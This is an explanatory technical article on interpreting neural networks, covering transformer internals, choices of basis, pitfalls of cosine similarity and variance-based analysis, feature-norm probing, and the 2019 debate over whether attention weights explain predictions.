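# Choosing representations for interpreting neural networks: embeddings, attention and activations

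## What is there to look at inside a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, the numbers that control this arithmetic, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate results will represent. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they represent. Its basic data are activations, or hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input.

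Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, but describing the activations usefully is harder. Researchers have tried using distances between vectors, maps of which words draw on which others, the firing of single neurons, directions or curved shapes in a high-dimensional space, and ordinary words. Each of these is a representation, meaning a choice of where to measure and what terms to describe the result in.

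Most interpretability work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the primary subject of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out how a network computes its output.

### One sentence through a transformer

A language model given the text "Rome is the capital of" has to predict what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, the text has five positions.

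For each token the model looks up a row in a table $W_E$ that has one row for every entry in its vocabulary:

$$h_{0,t} = W_E[\text{token}_t]$$

This row is the token embedding. It is fixed before any layer runs, so "capital" gets the same vector in a sentence about cities as in one about investment. The embedding doesn't encode word order, so the model has to add that separately. Older models add a position vector at this point, while most recent ones apply the position inside the attention step, according to the inventory of inspectable objects in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can compare token embeddings without running the model.

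From here on every position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer $\ell$ does this twice, once with its attention heads and once with a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this picture its current form. They treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Since layers only ever add to it, the vector after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum:

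$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) \right)$$

A researcher can therefore split the final state into the embedding and one contribution per component. The stream also has a vector at every layer and position. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the five tokens produce 485 vectors, counting the embeddings. An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has received output from about 100 times as many units as it has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

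An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the stream itself:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_s = W_K h_s, \qquad v_s = W_V h_s$$

The head then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ that it can see, which in a language model means position $t$ and everything before it. A softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one:

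$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query. Suppose that at "of" the scaled comparisons come to 2 for "Rome", 1 for "capital" and 0 for the other three tokens. The softmax then puts about 0.56 of the weight on "Rome", 0.21 on "capital" and just under 0.08 on each of the rest. These weights are the attention pattern, and for five tokens they fill a five-by-five table with zeros wherever a position would have to look ahead. The head finally mixes the values in these proportions and adds the result to the stream:

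$$\mathrm{head}(h)_t = W_O \sum_{s} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress that each head has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from them. The weight of 0.56 on "Rome" would be the same whether the head copied the city's name, its country or almost nothing. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the head's output vector as well as its attention pattern.

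The MLP then works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At every position, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a long vector in which each entry is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's row of $W_1$ determines what it responds to, and the neuron adds its column of $W_2$ to the stream in proportion to its activation. Newer models modify this design. Llama 3 multiplies each hidden unit by a gate, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only some of a large set of smaller MLPs.

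At the last position the model turns the final vector into a prediction, using a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, ideally with "Italy" near the top. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as starting with little more than the identity of the current token and changing until the next token can be read directly from it. A lens applies the same idea at an earlier stage. It is a fixed map from an intermediate activation to scores over the vocabulary, so it can be used to turn activations into words.

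### Place, units and tool

Studying the inside of a neural network involves three choices about where to measure, which units to describe the measurement in, and which tool to read it with. Published claims often don't distinguish these choices. For example, in the claim "a probe finds the country in layer 20", the place is the residual stream after layer 20, at a token that the claim should specify. The unit is a direction in that space. The tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations.

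Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Much of the older literature calls residual-stream vectors "embeddings", although after a few layers they hold far more information than the token embedding did. The meaning of "representation" also varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates the place where an activation is read from the units used to describe it, writing $a$ for the raw activation and keeping "representation" for $\phi(a)$, the same activation mapped into a basis where its structure may be easier to see.

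Separating the place from the units matters when researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns a new set of units and rebuilds activations from the few that are active. Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream, the output of the attention heads or the MLP neurons. If they compare SAE units with the neurons of the same MLP, only the units differ. Comparing an SAE on the residual stream with MLP neurons changes the place as well, so a difference in the result could come from either.

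Some units are harder to find than others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) sorts them by size and by whether they belong to the network itself. Whole layers, heads and single neurons are already in the network, and a researcher can check neurons one by one. Groups of neurons are harder to search because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups. Finding directions that do not line up with neurons requires training an extra component, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, which may introduce its own errors.

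Tools can change a network's internal states as well as read them. An intervention removes, replaces or adds to an internal state to see how the output changes. Steering is a related technique with a practical aim. It adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does.

### The same activation along different axes

A basis is the set of axes used to describe an activation. If a layer has two neurons and an input produces the activation (3, 4), both neurons look moderately active in the layer's own axes. The same activation can be described using the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Its coordinates are then the dot products 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

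No information is lost, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). But the two descriptions lead to different interpretations. In one, two neurons are moderately active and each needs an explanation, while in the other, one property is strongly present and a second is absent. We can't tell which description is better from arithmetic alone, because every pair of perpendicular axes describes the point equally well.

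For MLP neurons, the architecture gives a reason to prefer one pair of axes. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on which axes it acts along. If the vector just before the ReLU is (4, −3) in the neurons' own axes, the ReLU removes the negative entry and leaves (4, 0). In the turned axes the same vector is (0, 5), and a ReLU applied along those axes would leave it unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes like the neurons' own a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis gives training some incentive to line properties up with neurons, but does not guarantee that this happens.

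The residual stream has no such step. Every component reads it through a matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate the stream by a matrix $R$, replace each reading matrix $W$ with $W R^\top$, and multiply each writing matrix by $R$, every component receives the same numbers as before. This is because $R^\top R$ is the identity, so $W R^\top R h = W h$ for any stream vector $h$. *ARO* (2026) states that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix. Normalisation complicates this only slightly. RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, commutes with rotations. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction with equal entries everywhere, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fold that step into the neighbouring matrices.

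In theory the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, but in trained models they are not quite. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. They found that in a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values at some point. If properties lay along random directions, the coordinates of an activation should follow a bell curve. The measured distribution had much heavier tails, and randomly rotating the same activations restored the bell curve. LayerNorm was not the cause, because the heavy tails remained after a switch to an RMSNorm-like variant. When the researchers rotated a trained model's weights, its loss barely changed, so the finished model did not depend on the special coordinates.

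That left training itself, and they suspected Adam, the standard optimizer, which scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter language model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, and the special coordinates did not appear. That model is very small, but theory supports the same explanation. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The pairs stayed matched under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their combined query-key matrices were 56% apart. Singh rotated the queries and keys, not the stream, so this result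 supports the mechanism but does not test the outliers directly. A single stream coordinate may stand out, but the architecture gives researchers no reason to expect it to mean anything.

Researchers call the properties they hope to find along these axes "features". The word can mean either a property that the network represents or the learned unit that stands for it, and some definitions are stricter than others. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature, meaningful or not, while Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect behaviour that involves that concept.

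A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, so a high activation is not enough to determine which of them is in the input.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which causes limited error as long as few features are active at once.

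Superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out. If one property produces (3, 4) and another produces (4, −3), the first coordinate is 3 for one and 4 for the other, so by itself it looks polysemantic. Yet there are only two features in two dimensions, and they are perpendicular to each other, though not aligned with the coordinate axes. Experiments on learned features are needed to determine whether real language models also use superposition.

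### Four questions about an activation

A researcher looking at the activation over "of" may want to know what information it contains, where that information came from, whether the network uses it, or what the network computes with it. Researchers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Presence is the easiest to establish. If a probe can predict "Italy" from the activation, and can do the same for many other cities and countries, then the information is there. Joshi and colleagues place this kind of evidence at the level of association, the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. In their example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since something in an earlier layer could cause both the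 activations and the refusal.

The residual stream and the attention patterns help trace where information came from. The stream is a sum, so it can be separated into what each component added at a position, and the patterns show which positions each head drew on. Neither gives the full history, because by the later layers the vector at "capital" may already contain information that an earlier head copied from "Rome".

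Use calls for an intervention. Mueller and colleagues put it as an indirect effect. Choose some measure $m$ of the output, such as the probability of "Italy", and compare the normal run on input $x$, in which the internal state $z$ has its natural value $z_1$, with a run in which the researcher sets it to another value $z_2$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

If the difference is large, changing this state changes the output under the conditions of the test. Researchers usually average the difference over many prompts, and the average does not show what happened on any single one. Whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if this activation had been different is a counterfactual question, which Joshi and colleagues put on the top rung of the causal ladder. They regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

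Even an activation that the network uses can serve more than one computation. The model might combine "Rome" with "capital of" to retrieve the country, or it might raise "Italy" after any mention of Rome. Replacing the activation over "Rome" would lower the probability of "Italy" in both cases. Prompts such as "Rome is the birthplace of" help to separate the two. A full explanation is a circuit, a map of the components involved and what passes between them. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what caused the output rather than merely looking plausible. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit can pass a causal test and still be only one of several pathways that together produce the behaviour.

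## What do distances between embeddings show, and what do they hide?

Measuring the distances between a network's vectors is one of the simplest ways to study them. If two words have nearby vectors, the network may treat them as similar, and a researcher can look for such pairs without changing the network. The meaning of a distance depends on which vectors the researcher compares.

Token embeddings don't depend on context, so the distance between any two of them is fixed. In later layers, a word's vector varies with its context, so its distance to another word can change from one text to the next.

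The token embedding table contains less about meaning than one might expect. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes a replacement for learned embedding tables, examined nearest neighbours in the tables of six recent models. In DeepSeek-V3, the five tokens nearest to "run" were all "run" with different capitals or spacing. For the word families with the cleanest measurements, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours across all six models were variants of this kind. Neighbours can also change between layers. In a small GPT-2-style model, the embeddings nearest to "nation" included "world", "population" and "regime", but after the second layer the nearest vectors included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". Larger models may behave differently, but the example shows why a finding about token embeddings may not hold a few layers later.

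### What the common tools keep and discard

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on length, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, does take length into account. If all vectors have length one, the two measures rank neighbours identically, because $\|u - v\|^2 = 2(1 - \cos(u, v))$. Rotating the axes changes neither measure, so the residual stream's arbitrary basis does not affect them.

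A list of nearest neighbours shows their order but not their distances, so even the first entry may be far away. The list also doesn't show which property made that entry the closest.

Analogy arithmetic treats the difference between two vectors as a relation between the words. If the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near "queen", then the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". This example became famous with word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector. The usual test excludes the three input words from the search, although the result often lies closest to "king" itself. "Queen" may then be the nearest remaining word mainly because it was already close to "king".

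Two-dimensional plots discard far more information. A plot made with principal component analysis (PCA) shows only the two perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, so points that look close may be far apart along a direction it leaves out. t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points to keep neighbours in the original space close together on the page. They can reveal groups that PCA misses, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little, and the plot can change with the settings.

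Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare two networks whose neurons don't correspond. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs, makes a table for each network of the distances between every pair of inputs, and correlates the two tables. With 100 inputs, each table holds 4,950 distances. A high correlation means that the two networks group the inputs in similar ways. RSA doesn't show which directions produce the grouping or how either network uses it.

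Most of these tools give large differences between vectors more weight than small ones. This is a problem if a large difference has little effect on what the network computes, or if a small one has a large effect.

### One large coordinate can dominate the result

Suppose three words have these vectors, and the average over the whole vocabulary is (0, 0, 10):

$$a = (1, 0, 10), \qquad b = (0, 1, 10), \qquad c = (-1, 0, 10)$$

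The first two coordinates distinguish the words, while the third is large for all of them. On the first two coordinates alone, $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, and $a$ and $c$ are opposite, with a cosine of −1. The full vectors give a very different answer:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{0 + 0 + 100}{101} \approx 0.990, \qquad \cos(a, c) = \frac{-1 + 0 + 100}{101} \approx 0.980$$

Unrelated and opposite words now look almost the same. Subtracting the average vector restores the cosines of 0 and −1, but only because the third coordinate is constant. If it were 12 for $a$ and 8 for $b$, subtracting 10 would leave (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2). Their cosine is −0.8, which comes entirely from the third coordinate. Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which puts them all on the same scale. In a vector with hundreds of coordinates, the third one would then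 have little influence.

Researchers found this pattern in early transformer language models. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words and found that in the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Vectors that crowd into a narrow cone like this, instead of spreading out in all directions, are called anisotropic. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the anisotropy to individual coordinates. Cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one contributed, averaging over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

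In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity scores. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so that one coordinate had largely determined which pairs of words looked alike. In the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the top coordinate barely changed the similarities, and the new ones explained 99.9% of the variance in the old ones.

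The dominant coordinates were often unimportant to the model. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, though the mismatch between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. The values of these coordinates depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. Standardisation brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs in almost every layer. After standardisation, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones, although previous studies had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning.

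Newer models differ a great deal from one another. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo. In layers with very large activations, one or two principal components can hold 50% to 90% of the variance, so a PCA plot shows little else. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. In Llama the average stayed roughly flat across layers, whereas it rose in an earlier study that compared tokens within one prompt, where every vector draws on the same text.

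A cosine therefore means little without a baseline from the same model. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) provides baselines for text-embedding models, which are designed to produce vectors for comparison. The average cosine between two vocabulary tokens is 0.81 in instructor-large and 0.26 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, so a score of 0.8 is slightly below average in the first model and more than two standard deviations above average in the second. Word frequency also affects cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which the cosine between two uses of a word in the same sense fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a word 1,000 times as common would score about 0.1 lower.

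*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks every layer in two ways before it interprets any similarity. It averages the cosine over 10,000 random pairs and divides the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors. This ratio is near zero if the vectors are evenly spread and near one if they share a dominant direction. For $a$, $b$ and $c$ above, it is 0.996. A low average cosine alone doesn't show that the vectors are evenly spread, though. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that penalising high cosines during training moved the mean of the vectors but did not spread them evenly in all directions.

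According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), many modern language models use outlier dimensions in the last layer to favour frequent words in their predictions, so not all rogue dimensions are noise. This qualifies the 2021 result. Standardisation may help a researcher compare word meanings, but it also shrinks dimensions that the model uses.

### The same predictions with different cosines

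Cosine similarity can be unreliable even when no coordinate stands out. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied the linear models behind many recommender systems. These models predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and item's vectors.

Suppose a user has the embedding (3, 1) and two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the items is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of each item and halving the second changes the items to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Doing the reverse to the user changes it to (1.5, 2). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the items has risen to 0.88.

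One common training objective depends only on the model's predictions, so it can't distinguish between sets of vectors that give the same predictions. Steck and colleagues show that in an extreme case, the vectors can be rescaled without changing the predictions so that every pair of different items has a cosine of zero. Another common objective penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, which rules out this rescaling.

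Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is the training objective, not the measure. If training forces every vector to have length one, as it does in CLIP and many sentence-embedding models, a rescaling like the one above is impossible. Bouhsine concedes that normalising vectors after training doesn't repair them, and that deep networks can contain hidden scalings. The defence doesn't cover most language models, because they learn to predict tokens, and that objective doesn't directly control the cosines between their hidden states. The original proof doesn't cover them either, since it applies only to linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but they did not test this.

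### Predicting what people know about a word

Distances alone don't show what two nearby words have in common. To find out, some researchers train a model to predict a word's properties from its embedding. They take the properties from feature norms, which are lists of properties that people give for a word, such as "is a bird" for "raven". They often treat successful prediction as evidence that the embedding encodes the properties.

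*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that this inference fails. The experiments come from *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), which used BERT's layer-0 embeddings and three sets of norms. McRae has 541 concepts and 2,526 possible features, and Buchanan has 4,436 concepts and 3,981 features. Binder has ratings of 534 concepts on 62 scales, such as how strongly "sun" relates to "bright".

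The score for McRae and Buchanan is F1, which compares the predictor's ten highest-ranked features with those that people listed, and the score for Binder is a rank correlation. As controls, the researchers replaced the real features with a table of random numbers or with shuffled features, which kept the number of features for each concept but chose them at random. They also used each feature table to predict itself, to find the highest score the method could reach.

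| Norms | Real features | Ceiling, real | Shuffled features | Ceiling, shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that high scores come from artefacts of the method and the datasets, not from semantic content. They write that shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores" as real ones, but in their own table the shuffled scores are only 33% to 41% of the real ones.

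The predictor was tested on words it had not seen in training, and their embeddings contained no information about which features had been randomly assigned to them. At most, the predictor could learn general patterns, such as which features are common. The shuffled scores are therefore better treated as a baseline for guessing, and most of the gap between them and the real scores probably reflects information in the embeddings. A stricter control would give each word the complete feature list of another word, which would preserve how common each feature is.

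Other results support reading high scores more cautiously. The ceilings for the McRae and Buchanan norms are very low, partly because 67% of McRae's features and 37% of Buchanan's appear in only one concept each, so the predictor can't learn them from other words. These low ceilings make it hard to tell whether BERT captures one set of norms better than another.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the scale's name. The correlation was still 0.71. The scale names are the same for every word, so a predictor could learn much of this ranking without using the embedding.

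Another test replaced the categories in McRae with random ones, so that a raven might be a fruit or a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the concepts have 13 features on average and all but the categories stayed correct.

Herasimchyk and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion that fits the numbers better, which is that BERT's embeddings place similar concepts near each other, much as the human lists do. They checked how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the feature table were also its neighbours in the predicted table. The share was 37% for McRae, 18% for Buchanan and 56% for Binder, compared with 19%, 2% and 19% for shuffled features. But a raven's embedding could be close to those of other birds without containing "is a bird" as a separate property, and the prediction score doesn't show whether that property is there.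 These results cover only the input embeddings of one older model, so they are weak evidence about large language models in general.

### Variance is not importance

Distances can also hide information that a network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature determined one of the network's two outputs, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

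The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, with the average activation subtracted, and $W f(x)$ is the best linear prediction of it from the feature's value $f(x)$, the share of variance is:

$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x) - W f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

The group's follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

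A network can be equally accurate on an easy feature and a hard one because its output layer only has to separate two cases for each. For example, in a layer with two coordinates, the easy feature might set the first to 3 or −3 and the hard feature the second to 1 or −1. The easy feature then accounts for 9/10 of the variance, but the sign of each coordinate always gives the correct value of its feature.

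When the real network's activations were plotted on their first two PCA components, they formed two clean clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. It needed at least four components to do better. A t-SNE plot worked somewhat better with one easy feature, but the hard feature was difficult to find there too when the network had to learn several.

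The network did use the hard feature's small share of the variance. When the difference between the average activations with and without a feature was added to or subtracted from the activations, the network reversed its answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Networks usually learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

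The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These routes produce different intermediate activations, and the variance spreads across them. The researchers therefore counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. Doing this and training on the hard feature first eliminated the gap, but neither step was enough by itself.

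Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance, as did features that came later in the output of transformers that produced several answers in sequence. But easier features didn't always take up more variance. In ResNets, a common type of vision network, shape took up more variance than colour in images of single objects, although colour was easier to learn. In small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature took up slightly more variance. So one can't assume that the hidden features are the hard ones and correct for that.

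### When similar networks look different

These imbalances can make RSA misleading. The 2025 perspective by Lampinen and colleagues compares a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature with networks that compute only one of them. By RSA, the network that computes both looks very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones, although it shares one task with each.

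Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), networks that had learned several hard features looked more like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. Two networks can compute the same hard feature in different ways, and RSA then rates them as less similar even though their answers agree. The 2024 experiments gave similar results when RSA used cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance. Neuroscientists often use RSA to compare artificial networks with brains, where a high score could likewise reflect a few simple features that both systems represent strongly.

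Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of the same problem. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version for adding digits encrypts 2 and 3 by adding the secret random digits 7 and 4, which gives 9 and 7. A computer that has only these two numbers adds them and keeps the last digit of 16, which is 6. Anyone who knows the secret digits can then subtract 7 and 4 from 6, wrapping around from 0 to 9, to get the correct answer, 5. But because the secret digits are random, the distance between 9 and 7 gives no information about the distance between 2 and 3.

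Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications. At every step, the encrypted state contains all the information the calculation needs, in a form designed to look meaningless. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system can compute reliably without any readable geometry. They don't suggest that neural networks encrypt their activations. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and they think a similar need for efficiency may lead networks to use simpler formats.

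The researchers also reject the conclusion that studying representations is hopeless. The easy feature, which every method found, does control part of the network's behaviour, and the network with two tasks resembles the easy-only networks because they share a computation. Variance can also affect what new classifiers learn. When the researchers trained classifiers on the hidden layer, using labels that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature as the features became more predictive. However, the imbalance casts doubt on any claim to have found everything that matters.

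Ignoring variance wouldn't help, because many low-variance directions contain only noise. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour instead, by listing everything the system can do and checking whether the known features account for it. In the small network, changing the easy feature leaves the answers about the hard one intact, so this check would show that something else must be producing them.

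## When do attention patterns explain what a model did?

Attention patterns look easier to interpret than distances because a researcher can draw the attention weights as a heat map over the input words. Until 2019, researchers commonly used these weights to explain a model's output. For example, if a classifier put most of its attention on "waste" when it classified a film review as negative, they would conclude that "waste" was the reason. In 2019, researchers began to test whether the weights support such conclusions.

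### The dispute of 2019

Most of the models in these tests were not transformers. A recurrent network, usually a BiLSTM, read the text in both directions and produced a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averaged the hidden states, and a final layer with weights $\theta$ turned the average into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

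Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. With a BiLSTM encoder, the rank correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Both figures rose to about 0.65 with an encoder that processed each word separately.

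"Attention is not Explanation" held the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. One experiment shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. Another searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The paper measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many texts had alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

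This can happen when $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the same for every word. If it is always −4.6, the weighted average is −4.6 whatever the weights are, and the prediction is always 0.01. A BiLSTM can come close to this because every hidden state can draw on the whole text. Hospital records were an exception, as changing the weights affected the output much more when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

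Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed individual attention weights instead of rearranging them. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer, then repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight. In their main models, which took a weighted average over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in about 84% to 90% of cases, although most texts had ten or fewer sentences. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the largest weight.

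They also removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for words encoded separately. However, the test measures the importance of hidden states, and a BiLSTM's hidden state at "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words.

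In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the alternative weights. A trained component computes the attention weights from the text, so replacing them by hand creates a combination that the model might never produce. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom in choosing them. Also, the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false.

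Some of the tasks were poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with equal weights on every word, the F1 score on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned attention weights can't explain much about a model that performs almost as well without them. On the diabetes task, however, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a complete adversary for each dataset, a model that had to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This was possible, but harder than the text-by-text search had suggested. On film reviews, the adversary's attention weights diverged from the original model's by an average of 0.405, with no loss of accuracy. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different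 weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

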